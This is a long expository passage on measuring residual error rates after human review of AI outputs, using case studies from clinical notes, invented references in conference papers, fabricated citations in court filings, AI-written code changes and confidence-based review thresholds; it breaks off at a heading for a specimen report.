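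Software engineers have used capture–recapture to decide whether to inspect a document again. In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied it to inspections of software designs, comparing the faults that different reviewers found. In 2000 Lionel Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspection data. No version was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and estimates of the number of defects could be much too low. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

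Estimates from two auditors are too low when both find the same errors easy and miss the same hard ones, for the reasons given in the previous section. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each auditor independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 20 errors on average, and about 16 are on both lists. The simple formula gives an estimated total of about 24 errors, almost exactly the number the auditors have found between them, so they appear to have found everything although about 16 errors remain.

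In terms of the auditors' catch rates and the covariance from the previous section, the simple estimate is roughly

true total × d₁d₂ / (d₁d₂ + covariance)

In this example, d₁ and d₂ are both 0.5 and the covariance is 0.16, so the estimate is 0.25/0.41, or 61%, of the true total. Separate estimates for easy and hard errors would solve the problem in theory if the evaluator knew which errors were which, but each auditor finds only about two of the hard errors, and the two auditors would usually find none in common.

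The estimate can also be too high. If one auditor concentrates on drug doses and the other on omissions, their lists will overlap very little even if together they have found nearly everything. The estimate also rises if they describe one error differently and the evaluator counts it as two, or if their lists include false alarms. A third person should confirm each finding and match the lists before anyone calculates the total. The auditors also shouldn't discuss the outputs until both lists are final, because shared findings would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

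High agreement between auditors doesn't show that they found most of the errors. Li and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 592 of 600 discarded records (98.7%) before discussion. But only four of the 600 turned out to be mistakes, fewer than the eight records on which the reviewers disagreed. Nearly all of the agreement was therefore about records that the models had been right to discard. An evaluator should report how many confirmed errors each auditor found and how many both found, since percentage agreement doesn't show either number.

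As with reviewers, it helps to choose auditors with different strengths. One might check each claim against its source while another redoes the document from the original material to look for omissions. Capture–recapture can't account for errors that neither auditor could have found with the sources and knowledge available. For example, if a patient gave the wrong dose during a recorded consultation, two auditors who compared the note with the recording would both pass the note, and only someone with the prescription could find the mistake.

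## Residual errors found in medicine, science, law and software

Few published studies measure all three error rates on the same outputs. The best evidence from medicine comes from tracking one set of documents through every stage of review. In science, auditors have checked the references in papers that had already passed peer review. In law and software, most published figures count only errors that somebody noticed later.

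### Dictated clinical notes

Hospitals used software to draft clinical notes long before language models. A doctor dictated the note, speech-recognition software transcribed it, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) counted the errors at each stage in 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two US health-care organisations.

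The researchers sampled notes at random within each type, such as discharge summaries and office notes. A medical or pharmacy student played each recording repeatedly and wrote an exact transcript as the reference. Annotators compared this transcript with the software's draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note. Two doctors then judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care.

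| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Notes with any error | 96.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

The study gives both the raw and the residual error rate for the same notes, under the same standard. Of the signed notes, 42% contained an error, even though the residual rate was only 0.3 errors per 100 words. About one in 13 signed notes contained an error that could affect care, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 12%. The study does not report the perceived rate, because nobody asked the doctors how many errors they thought the notes contained.

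Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and doctors then reduced the remaining 41 by about half. These net reductions can differ from the share of errors that the reviewers caught. If the doctors introduced any new errors, they must have removed more than 20 old ones. They also deleted material from 17% of the notes, which could have removed errors they hadn't noticed.

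Some doctors appear to have signed notes without reading them closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a marked blank for the doctor to fill in. These blanks are among the easiest errors to spot, yet sixteen signed notes still contained them, and in three instances the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many notes had blanks before signing, so we can't calculate the share that doctors overlooked.

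The study also found that the institution with the higher raw error rate had the lower residual rate. The software made 7.6 errors per 100 words at one institution and 6.6 at the other. After review, the first institution's notes had 0.2 errors per 100 words and the second's had 0.6. This residual difference is probably not due to chance, although the raw difference could be. Part of the residual difference may come from the mix of notes, since only one institution contributed office notes, which had the fewest errors after signing.

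The signed notes may contain more errors than the table shows. The students consulted the transcriptionist's version while writing the reference transcript, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes. Two annotators independently checked only 33 of the 651 note versions, none of them signed notes. Together they found 329 errors, but only 171 were on both lists. If each annotator found about the same number, the capture–recapture formula suggests that each caught roughly two-thirds of all the errors in those notes. Most of the errors found by only one annotator were minor, so the count of clinically significant errors is probably more reliable than the total.

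The residual rate at signing also understates the error rate in the notes other staff saw. Colleagues could read notes before they were signed, and half of the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature, with some waiting weeks or months. For those readers, the 14.7% in the middle column is closer to the relevant rate than 7.8%.

The design would work well for AI scribes, but the numbers don't apply to them. Speech-recognition software can get the doctor's words wrong, while an AI scribe also selects which parts of a conversation to include in the note. Auditors would therefore need a list of required facts as well as an exact transcript. Usually, no transcriptionist corrects an AI scribe's note before the clinician signs it. Zhou and colleagues warned that errors might increase if clinicians had to do all the editing and had too little time for it.

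O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of AI-assisted clinical documentation published from 2015 to 2025. In their discussion of how clinicians edit drafts, they report that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures match the shares of notes with such errors in the 2018 study, where transcriptionists and doctors both contributed to the reduction. The doctors' review accounted only for the fall from 14.7% to 7.8%.

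The review reports no audit of signed AI-scribe notes. One may exist, since the review excluded studies set only in hospital wards or emergency departments and its searches stopped at the end of 2025. The review gives raw error rates of 1.47% of note sentences for hallucinations and 3.45% of transcript sentences for omissions. The audit of three AI scribes also measured raw error, and the California pilot measured perceived error. None of these studies measured the residual error rate, which is the rate a patient would most want to know.

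Auditors need the recording, but O'Kane and colleagues note that some products don't keep it and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. A hospital that wanted to audit signed notes would have to keep a random sample of recordings, with the patients' consent, until the auditors had finished. Some patients will refuse. In one study the review covers, 81.6% of patients consented to an AI scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% consented after a fuller one that covered data storage and corporate involvement. If patients with sensitive problems refuse more often, the audit will underrepresent their notes.

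### Invented references in scientific papers

References are a convenient place to look for AI errors that survived peer review, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, while checking a scientific claim can take an expert days. Two audits checked references in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and their results seem to conflict.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). Its software flagged references that it couldn't find online, and a human expert checked the ones that the company published. The company listed 100 false references in 51 or 53 papers (it gives both numbers), or about 1.1% of the papers scanned. One paper contained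 13 of the 100. Some of the false references should have been easy to spot, such as two whose first author was "Firstname Lastname".

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built RefChecker for the other audit, *Phantom References*. The tool looks up each reference in several bibliographic databases and searches the web for any it can't match. They ran it on accepted papers from NeurIPS, two other machine-learning conferences and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. Usually fewer than 1% of references were false, but roughly one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two that were likely invented. A 5% rate at NeurIPS would mean about 265 such papers, five times as many as GPTZero listed, even without counting papers with only one likely invented reference.

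Much of the gap probably comes from what each team set out to count. GPTZero published 100 confirmed examples but says it found hundreds, so 1.1% is the share of papers on its list, not an estimate of the share affected. Russinovich and colleagues counted every reference their tool classed as likely invented. The definitions also differ. GPTZero counted references with the kinds of mistake that AI models tend to make. RefChecker counts works that don't exist and real works with a substantially wrong list of authors, whoever made the mistake. A researcher who carelessly copied the wrong authors from another paper could therefore add to RefChecker's count but not to GPTZero's.

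The two RefChecker figures are consistent. If every paper has 50 references, 0.7% of references are false, and the errors are independent, about 5% of papers will contain at least two false references. If false references cluster in a few papers, a rate of 0.2% could produce the same 5%.

With rates this low, false alarms matter a lot. If a tool wrongly flagged 0.3% of valid references, about 1% of papers with 50 references would have two or more false flags by chance. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows how large the problem can be without a second check. An automated pipeline failed to verify 939 (17%) of 5,514 references in survey papers about AI. In 78.5% of those failures, the software had misread the text of the reference, and another 16.4% were broken links. Only 5.1% of the failures, about 48 references or 0.9% of all those examined, resembled no real work.

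RefChecker's web search should remove many false alarms of this kind. Running the same tool on papers written before ChatGPT existed is a useful further test, because anything it flags there is either a false alarm or a human mistake. Russinovich and colleagues found that the rate rose at several conferences after ChatGPT's release, which is better evidence that AI contributed to the problem than the 2025 rate alone.

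Two other audits also found faulty references in a small percentage of papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that 2.3% of papers at a 2026 computing-education conference had at least one invented reference, after people had checked the suspicious ones by hand. Most of those turned out to be valid variants or ordinary mistakes. A larger audit, *GhostCite*, found invalid or invented references in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences, according to a summary by Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library. That sample goes back to 2020, so the average includes years in which hardly anyone used language models to write papers.

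None of these audits shows how many false references somebody caught before publication. Comparing the rate of invented references in published papers with the raw error rates of language models can't show this either, because nobody knows what share of the published references came from a model. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for references in computer science and found that between 14% and 95% were invented, depending on the model. The rate in published papers is usually below 1%. If models supplied only 1% of the references and half of those were invented, the published rate would be 0.5% even if authors and reviewers caught none of them.

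Peer review records would help measure the share of errors that review catches, but most are private. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of language-technology conferences, mostly covers accepted papers and calls for conferences to release rejected papers and other review materials. Suppose one conference receives 60 papers with invented references and rejects 10 of them for that reason, while another receives 500 and rejects 450. Both publish 50 such papers, but the first caught 17% of the cases and the second 90%.

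To estimate how often reviewers catch invented references, we would need to know which papers they rejected or had corrected because of those references. Even a full list of rejected papers would not be enough. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its main-track submissions in 2025, so most papers with invented references would have been rejected even if no reviewer had checked the references.

Better evidence may come from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired GPTZero to check future submissions for invented references. If ICLR published the number of confirmed cases found at submission, and someone else audited the accepted papers, the two figures would show what share of invented references the screening caught. The auditors should use a different tool, since GPTZero's would probably miss the same references again.

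These audits give a residual error rate for one easily checked kind of mistake, as a share of all papers, including those written without AI. They don't show whether the real references support the claims attached to them, and they don't give a perceived error rate. Tay reports that 41.5% of the 97 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* copy reference entries without checking them, but this doesn't show how many errors they think they make.

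### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such incidents. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the database contained more than 2,000 cases, most involving people who represented themselves. Williams puts the count at over 2,293.

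To calculate a residual error rate from these counts, we would also need the number of AI-assisted filings and the number of invented citations that nobody noticed.

Williams cites studies of raw error in which general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. These are rates per question for particular tools at one point in time, so they don't show how many drafts contain an invented case. None of these sources measures how often lawyers think their tools are wrong.

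An invented citation enters the database only after a judge, clerk or opponent notices it, a court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose lawyers and litigants had submitted a million AI-assisted filings and the database contained 2,000 cases. If the database were complete, 0.2% of the filings would be affected. If only one affected filing in 20 reached it, the rate would be 4%. Nobody knows the actual number of AI-assisted filings or the share of affected filings that reach the database.

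Customer complaints and retractions of scientific papers are lower bounds for the same reason. Retractions usually give a particularly low count because the journal or conference also has to decide that the error is serious enough to justify one. According to Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS treats invented references as grounds for revoking a paper's acceptance. But the papers on GPTZero's list had already been presented and published before anyone reported their invented references, so counting retractions at that point would probably have missed all of those references.

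A count is a lower bound only if every case in it is a real error. Charlotin includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI involvement but nobody confirmed it. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it counts suspected and confirmed cases together. Adding the UK total to the worldwide one could also count some cases twice.

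Trends in the counts are even harder to interpret. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* uses Charlotin's data to report 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025. However, Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) describes research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. That number may have fallen because lawyers started checking their citations, models invented fewer of them, or judges stopped writing decisions about a problem that no longer surprised them.

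The same doubt applies to the earlier rise. eDiscovery Today considers whether people had become better at identifying cases, but argues that they would then have found many more from 2023 and 2024 as well. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because judges and opponents read new filings closely and have little reason to reread old ones.

AI use in filings has probably grown too. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. If AI use has grown, recorded cases could increase even while the error rate per AI-assisted filing falls.

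The mix of recorded errors also depends on how easy each kind is to notice. According to Legal Reader, the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A clerk can discover an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real case to see that a brief misrepresents it. Misrepresentation could therefore be more common in filings than invented cases, even though it makes up only about a quarter of the recorded errors.

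Similarly, LawDistrict's finding that 60% of the US cases involved self-represented litigants doesn't show that they make more errors per filing than lawyers do. That comparison would require the number of AI-assisted filings from each group.

Researchers could probably measure the rate of invented citations directly by drawing filings at random from court records and looking up every citation. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records. If about 1% of filings contain an invented citation, a random sample of around 1,500 would be enough to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point. Researchers should report lawyers' filings separately from those of self-represented litigants, many of whom had no competent reviewer. They should also check some filings from before 2022 to see how often people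 cite nonexistent cases without AI. This method would still miss omitted authorities and most bad arguments.

### Code changes at a software company

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI.

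The average number of pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

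Despite this, the company's two simplest quality measures hardly changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests that end up in the main code, as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

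Nobody checked a sample of the code before or after review, so the raw and residual error rates are both unknown. The merge rate is the closest measure of the perceived error rate, but developers also abandon pull requests that contain no mistake. Calling the merge rate "flat" is a little generous, since it fell from 91% to 85% and the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

A merge does not show that anyone competent checked the code. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most pull requests that combined human and AI work were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Their human reviewers looked at about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June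 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen by more than half for both kinds. An error rate for merged changes would therefore combine reviewed and unreviewed work, and an auditor should report a separate rate for each.

A revert means that someone wanted to undo a change, often because it broke something. A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and finds undoing that change easier than repairing it. Revert counts therefore miss many defects. They can also include changes that worked but that the company no longer wanted, so a revert count is a lower bound on defects only after someone has checked the reason for each revert.

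Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in a month. Ten break something immediately and are reverted, and 20 contain hidden defects that will take a year to surface. After adopting AI, the company merges 2,000 changes in a month, of which 20 break something immediately and are reverted, and 100 contain hidden defects. The revert rate is 1% in both months, but the share of defective changes has doubled from 3% to 6%, and the number of changes with hidden defects has risen from 20 to 100.

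Growth in volume also lowers the revert rate when reverts come later than the changes they undo. At the company He and colleagues studied, total volume grew by about 9% a month on average. At that pace, if developers always reverted the same share of changes after one month, dividing a month's reverts by that month's pull requests would understate the share by about 8%, or by about 40% if the delay were six months. Reverts per developer increased by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests per developer increased by a factor of 1.8.

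The study also compares AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month. The AI-authored ones were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts of earlier changes. A developer can often undo a change without asking an AI, so one would expect few reverts to carry the AI label. This comparison doesn't measure how often AI-authored code is later reverted, so it isn't evidence that the code is safer.

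He and colleagues also found that, within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-authored pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This test would detect only defects that surfaced within two weeks and that the same person fixed, and it didn't check whether the fix touched the same files. Over the whole period, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold growth in all pull requests. The extra fixes could be repairs to new AI-written code or to old code that developers finally had time to fix, and the researchers couldn't tell which without the company's bug reports.

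The share of AI-authored code was highest in the last months of the study, when there was the least time left to find defects before the data ended in April 2026. A fairer comparison would follow every change for the same period, say six months, and trace each reported bug to the change that introduced it. To estimate unreported defects, the company would also need experienced engineers to test a random sample of merged changes, including those that no human had reviewed.

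## Deciding how much output to review

An organisation that uses thousands of AI outputs a week may not have enough reviewers to check them all. It can check either a random sample or the outputs most likely to be wrong, and use the rest unread. The second approach usually removes more errors for the same work, but only if something about an output, such as the model's stated confidence, helps predict whether it is wrong.

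### Ranking outputs by confidence

Suppose an AI system extracts 1,000 elements, such as fees and dates, from financial documents and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers start with the elements the system is least confident about, and we assume for now that they correct every error they come to.

| Share reviewed | Errors among the reviewed elements | Error rate across all 1,000 afterwards | Error rate among the unread elements |
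| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 20 | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 49% | 35 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 45 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 50 | 0% | – |

If the reviewers had picked 49% of the elements at random, they would have found about half the errors, and the residual rate would be about 2.5% instead of 1.5%.

Machine-learning researchers call this approach selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers often trace the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that the system releases without review, and a risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among those outputs against coverage. One can either set a target error rate and maximise coverage, or set a target coverage and minimise the error rate (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*,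 2024). Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first route with an image classifier in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five. They could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability if the classifier answered for only about 60% of the images.

Developers often summarise a confidence score by its AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given raw error rate, the AUROC depends only on the average share of errors found across all amounts of review, from none to all of the outputs. That average is of little use to an organisation that can review only 5% of its outputs. In one of their tests on maths problems, two scores had indistinguishable AUROCs, but at 5% review one of them found 9.3 percentage points more of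 the errors.

### Low error rates with little output

A system can also reach a low error rate by deleting nearly everything. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) had two small models answer 60 questions from each of three datasets using retrieved documents. Software split each answer into claims and deleted those that matched the documents too loosely. Rehman and Yeh chose the cut-off using half the questions, aiming for 95% of answers to contain no unsupported claim, and tested it on the other half.

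The filter met the target in all six combinations of model and dataset, with 95.8% to 97.2% of answers fully supported, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and an answer with no claims left counted as fully supported. In the worst case, about 90 of every 100 answers were empty, six had only supported claims, and nearly four contained an unsupported claim, which is more than a third of the answers with content. The paper's figure is 28%, probably because it averages over many splits of the data. Both figures are within the 24% to 44% range for unfiltered answers, so users who received an answer may have gained little from the filter.

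These models are old and the samples are small, but the problem applies to any filter. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also finds that highly factual output can be of little use, and that such filters become unreliable when new questions differ from the ones used to set the cut-off. Reports should therefore give the yield alongside the residual error rate. Having people check doubtful outputs instead of deleting them can keep the yield high, but it takes reviewer time.

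### The Checking Problem

Ahuja's *The Checking Problem* (July 2026), the study mentioned earlier in which more accurate outputs needed more review, tested four models on six workflows: extracting fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under EU investment rules, summarising a filing, and comparing several filings. Each model did each task in three configurations. In the plain one, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each element, and to decline when the document didn't contain the answer. The third added a pass in which the model checked its output against the source. Three runs of each gave 5,093 scored elements.

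Ahuja used half the cases to set a confidence threshold so that inspecting everything below it would keep residual errors to 1% of elements. Ahuja then applied the threshold to the other half.

| Configuration | Accuracy before review | Share to review | Combinations of model and workflow that stayed within 1% | Time per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
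| With sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With self-checking as well | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% review rate for plain tools arises partly because Ahuja's method requires a confidence threshold and these tools have none. A team without confidence scores could still review less. If 3.8% of elements are wrong, perfect reviewers who checked a random 74% would reduce the overall error rate to 1%, although the unread elements would still have an error rate of 3.8%. In field extraction, every model was 100% accurate in every configuration, so a team that had confirmed this on enough of its own documents might not need to review the extracted fields at all.

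Self-checking reduced the review share by about five points but took nearly twice as long to run as the version with sources and confidence. The self-checking version failed to hold the error tolerance in four of 20 combinations and the version without it failed in three, although the paper's abstract says only the self-checking version fails. Other evidence on self-checking is mixed. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model's self-checks ranked its answers to science questions much better than its average word probabilities did. Dropping the least confident fifth of answers left an error rate of 27% instead of 37%. On a test of common misconceptions, however, self-checking did much worse than another score based on word probabilities.

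A bank should not plan its staffing around the 49%. Accuracy averaged 80% in reconciliation, compared with 100% in field extraction, and in summarisation the models' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right. Ahuja used a script to generate the documents for four of the six workflows, so that the correct answers would be known exactly, and acknowledges that real documents are messier. One answer key was still wrong, which made two models' correct answers look like mistakes. The study has a single author, and its calculation assumes that reviewers correct every wrong element they inspect.

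### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

A team that chooses the threshold after seeing where the errors are can easily underestimate how much it needs to review. Suppose a pilot has ten errors in 200 elements, and the team can tolerate two (1%). With hindsight, the team can stop reviewing right after the eighth error in the ranking. In the next batch, the errors will be at different places in the ranking, and the same threshold may leave four or five. Two errors in 200 are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, and that range doesn't account for the team having chosen the threshold to get that result.

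For Ahuja's tools with sources and confidence, the review share was 40% with a threshold chosen in hindsight and 49% with one set in advance. The paper's statement that hindsight understates the work by a factor of about 2.7 is based on the plain tools, where the shares were 37.5% and 100%. For the self-checking tools, the share was higher with hindsight, at 47% against 44%. One likely reason is that the thresholds set in advance sometimes sent too little output to review and so let too many errors through.

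The same problem arises when an organisation decides which kinds of task need no review. Lijo imagines tasks on which a model is right 80% of the time, with ten test drafts for each. If the organisation labels a task reliable when at least nine drafts pass, it will label 38% of the tasks reliable by luck alone, and their measured accuracy will be 93%. In both cases, the organisation can avoid the problem by choosing on one sample and measuring on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends testing the chosen threshold only once on the held-out sample, because a team that keeps adjusting the threshold is again choosing with hindsight.

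A simulation shows how a team might decide when to stop reviewing. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5-mini decided whether each change of treatment began a new "line of therapy", which researchers need to know before they can compare patients. Clinicians had already made all these decisions, so the researchers could simulate reviewing patients in different orders.

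To get the share of patients with any mistake down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients in random order, or 62% if they started with those for whom the model stated the least confidence. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide because it was at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of decisions. Oni and colleagues' method scores each decision by how often clinicians have overruled the model on similar ones, and with it they had to review 45% of patients. Someone who knew where all the mistakes were would have had to review 30%.

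The 45% also depends on hindsight, because a real team can't see when the residual rate reaches 5%. It would need an estimate, which Oni and colleagues get by adding up the estimated chance of a mistake for each unreviewed patient and dividing by the number of patients. This estimate typically reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients, when the true rate was already 2.1%. A team that relied on the model's stated confidence would have continued to 84%. Oni and colleagues' estimate was cautious here but might not be elsewhere, and reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed cases would test it. The 100 simulated groups all came from the same 136 patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

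### When reviewers miss errors

Both of these studies treat reviewers as perfect. To see how much this matters, take the 1,000 elements again, with 490 reviewed and 35 of the 50 errors among them. Perfect reviewers leave 15 errors, or 1.5%. If reviewers catch and fix only 80% of the errors in front of them, they remove 28 and leave 22, or 2.2%. In general, if reviewers introduce no new errors,

residual rate = e × (1 − share of errors in the reviewed part × share of those caught and fixed)

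Here the overall error rate is 5% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 2.2%. The rate is 1.4% (7 of 490) among the reviewed elements and 2.9% (15 of 510) among the unreviewed ones. To get back to 1.5% overall, these reviewers would have to check about three-quarters of the elements instead of half. They could not get below 1%, because they would miss ten errors even if they checked everything.

In this example, carefully checking only the doubtful half leaves about 22 errors. Quickly checking all 1,000 elements leaves fewer, as long as reviewers catch and fix more than 56% of all errors. If halving the time per element reduced their success from 80% to 60%, they should still check everything. But errors are more common in the doubtful half (7.1%, against 5% overall), and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so checking only that half could have a further advantage. A team can compare the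 two options by running a planted-error test both ways.

### What a check costs

The share of outputs reviewed is only a rough measure of the time review takes, since doubtful outputs may take longer to check than easy ones. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's attempt. As Lijo points out, a workflow that reviews every output can therefore be at most 3.7 times as fast as the expert alone, however good or quick the AI is. Errors that review misses also take time to fix later, and *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that productivity studies should count this rework.

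A check is worth its cost if

error rate among the outputs next in line × share caught and fixed > cost of a check / cost of a missed error

In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, a full check counted as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so a check by a perfect reviewer saves time only where the error rate is above 4.5%. Of the 1,000 elements, the 200 with the lowest confidence have an error rate of 10%, the next 290 have 5.2%, and the 310 after that have 3.2%. Perfect reviewers should therefore stop after 490. Reviewers who fix only 80% of errors should stop after 200, because their checks save time only where the error rate is above 5.6%. A team that has to meet a fixed error limit would instead need to review more elements if its reviewers missed some errors.

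The answers most likely to be wrong may also be hard to repair. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and simulated reviewing 20% of the set. They compared ranking answers by risk alone with a ranking that also favoured serious and easily repaired errors. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unread, but after repairs, 88% of the wrong answers remained under the first ranking and 72% under the second. The second ranking reviewed more errors that could be fixed from the evidence, such as wrong numbers, but it left unread all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. Park and colleagues count an answer that reviewers can't repair as still in use. If reviewers could discard such answers, the two rankings would do about equally well.

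### Payment errors in a simulation

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, combines detection, correction and cost. The error rate is the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. The simulation starts from errors that government auditors found in 2024, but the AI tool is hypothetical and the success rates are assumptions.

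It compares three ways to choose what reviewers check before a payment goes out. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers then search parts of each file, such as earned income. Each search takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting the errors in that part. In the second, an AI tool flags specific discrepancies, with the same 80% chances of detection and correction as before. One flag in five is a false alarm, and each flag takes a reviewer 5 minutes. The third combines the two methods, so reviewers check the flags first and then search the files that have none.

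The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that start at 6% or above each approach brings below that level.

| Assumptions | Risk ranking alone | AI flags alone | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 25 | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors instead of 80% | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors instead of 80% | 25 | 17 | 24 |
| Searches succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% | 27 | 19 | 27 |

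AI flags alone do equally badly in the second and third rows because 60% × 80% of visible errors get corrected either way. The combined approach does slightly worse when reviewers fail than when the AI does, because reviewers may still search a file if the AI flags nothing in it, but nobody looks at the file again if they mishandle a flag. An organisation with a similar process should therefore measure both how well the AI flags errors and how well reviewers deal with the flags.

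Where both approaches reach the target, risk ranking alone typically takes about seven times as much time as the combined approach. Much of this difference follows from the assumptions. A flag takes 5 minutes to review and leads to a correction 64% of the time, or about 8 minutes per correction. Searching takes 20 minutes per correction even if every part searched contains an error, and 200 minutes if one in ten does. The ratio falls to 2.8 if searches succeed 80% of the time, and to 3.5 if each search takes 5 minutes instead of 10. The combined approach still took less time in most of these jurisdictions under every alternative Chohlas-Wood tried, which is better evidence for it than the factor of seven.

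The simulation also uses hindsight to pick the best parts of the file to search at each level of spending, which makes both approaches that include searches look better than they would in practice. The costs exclude building the AI tool and correcting the errors. The starting error rates are generally a few percentage points below the official ones, so real states would probably find the 6% target harder to reach.

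## Reporting the rates as evidence of reliability

People who read an error rate usually want to know what it implies for their own hospital, court or company. To judge that, they need the raw, perceived and residual rates, all counted in the same unit and under the same review standard, along with the conditions that produced them. Williams argues that users of legal AI need to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm, but that existing studies of legal tools measure only the first.

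### A specimen report

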